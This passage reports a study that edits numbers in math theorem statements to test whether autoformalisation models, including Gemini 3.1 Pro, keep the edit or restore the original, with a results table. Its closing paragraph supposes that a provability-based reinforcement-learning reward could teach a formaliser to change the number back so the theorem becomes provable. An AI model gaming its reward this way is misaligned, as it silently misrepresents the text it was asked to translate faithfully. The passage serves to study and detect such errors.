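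For each edit, a language model marks the numbers that can change, and a program picks one and changes it slightly. In one problem, log_y *w* = 40 becomes log_y *w* = 43. The edited theorem may be false, but a faithful translation should still contain 43. A language model classifies each output as following the edit, restoring the original number, or unclear. Classifying outputs this way is easier than judging the meaning of a whole statement because the correct number is known in advance. The researchers checked 150 verdicts by hand, including some on other kinds of edit, and questioned two of them.

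The table shows how often the models followed a changed number in the theorem's statement, leaving out unclear outputs.

| Model | miniF2F | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 82.9% | 62.4% |
| ProofBridge | 78.6% | 57.4% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 75.0% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 66.3% | 48.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 58.9% | 44.6% |
| ProofFlow | 52.8% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.8% | 14.2% |

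Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best results on the unedited problems and the worst on the edited ones. A judge accepted 82.0% of its miniF2F statements before the edits and 28.2% afterwards. In most cases it restored the original number, either because it had memorized the problem or inferred which number made sense. A high score on a well-known benchmark can therefore overstate how closely a model follows the text. The results at the top of the table should also be read with caution, because about 70% of the smallest Kimina model's outputs were unclear.

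The test was harder than ordinary statement translation because the researchers edited the statement but left the informal proof unchanged, so the models received contradictory text, and because the prompt asked for Lean that compiles. A model that restored the old number may have been following the proof. Gui and colleagues found that models followed the edit even less often when it was in the proof instead. Gemini followed it in 4.1% of the clear cases on miniF2F.

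The study did not include FormaRL or ReForm, so it provides no evidence about their rewards. But its method could be used to compare a formaliser before and after reinforcement learning, with only the statement as input. This would be especially informative for a reward that includes provability, because changing a number often makes a theorem false, and such a reward could train the policy to change the number back. The test can detect only this kind of error, so it would miss a statement that contains the new number but leaves out a hypothesis.
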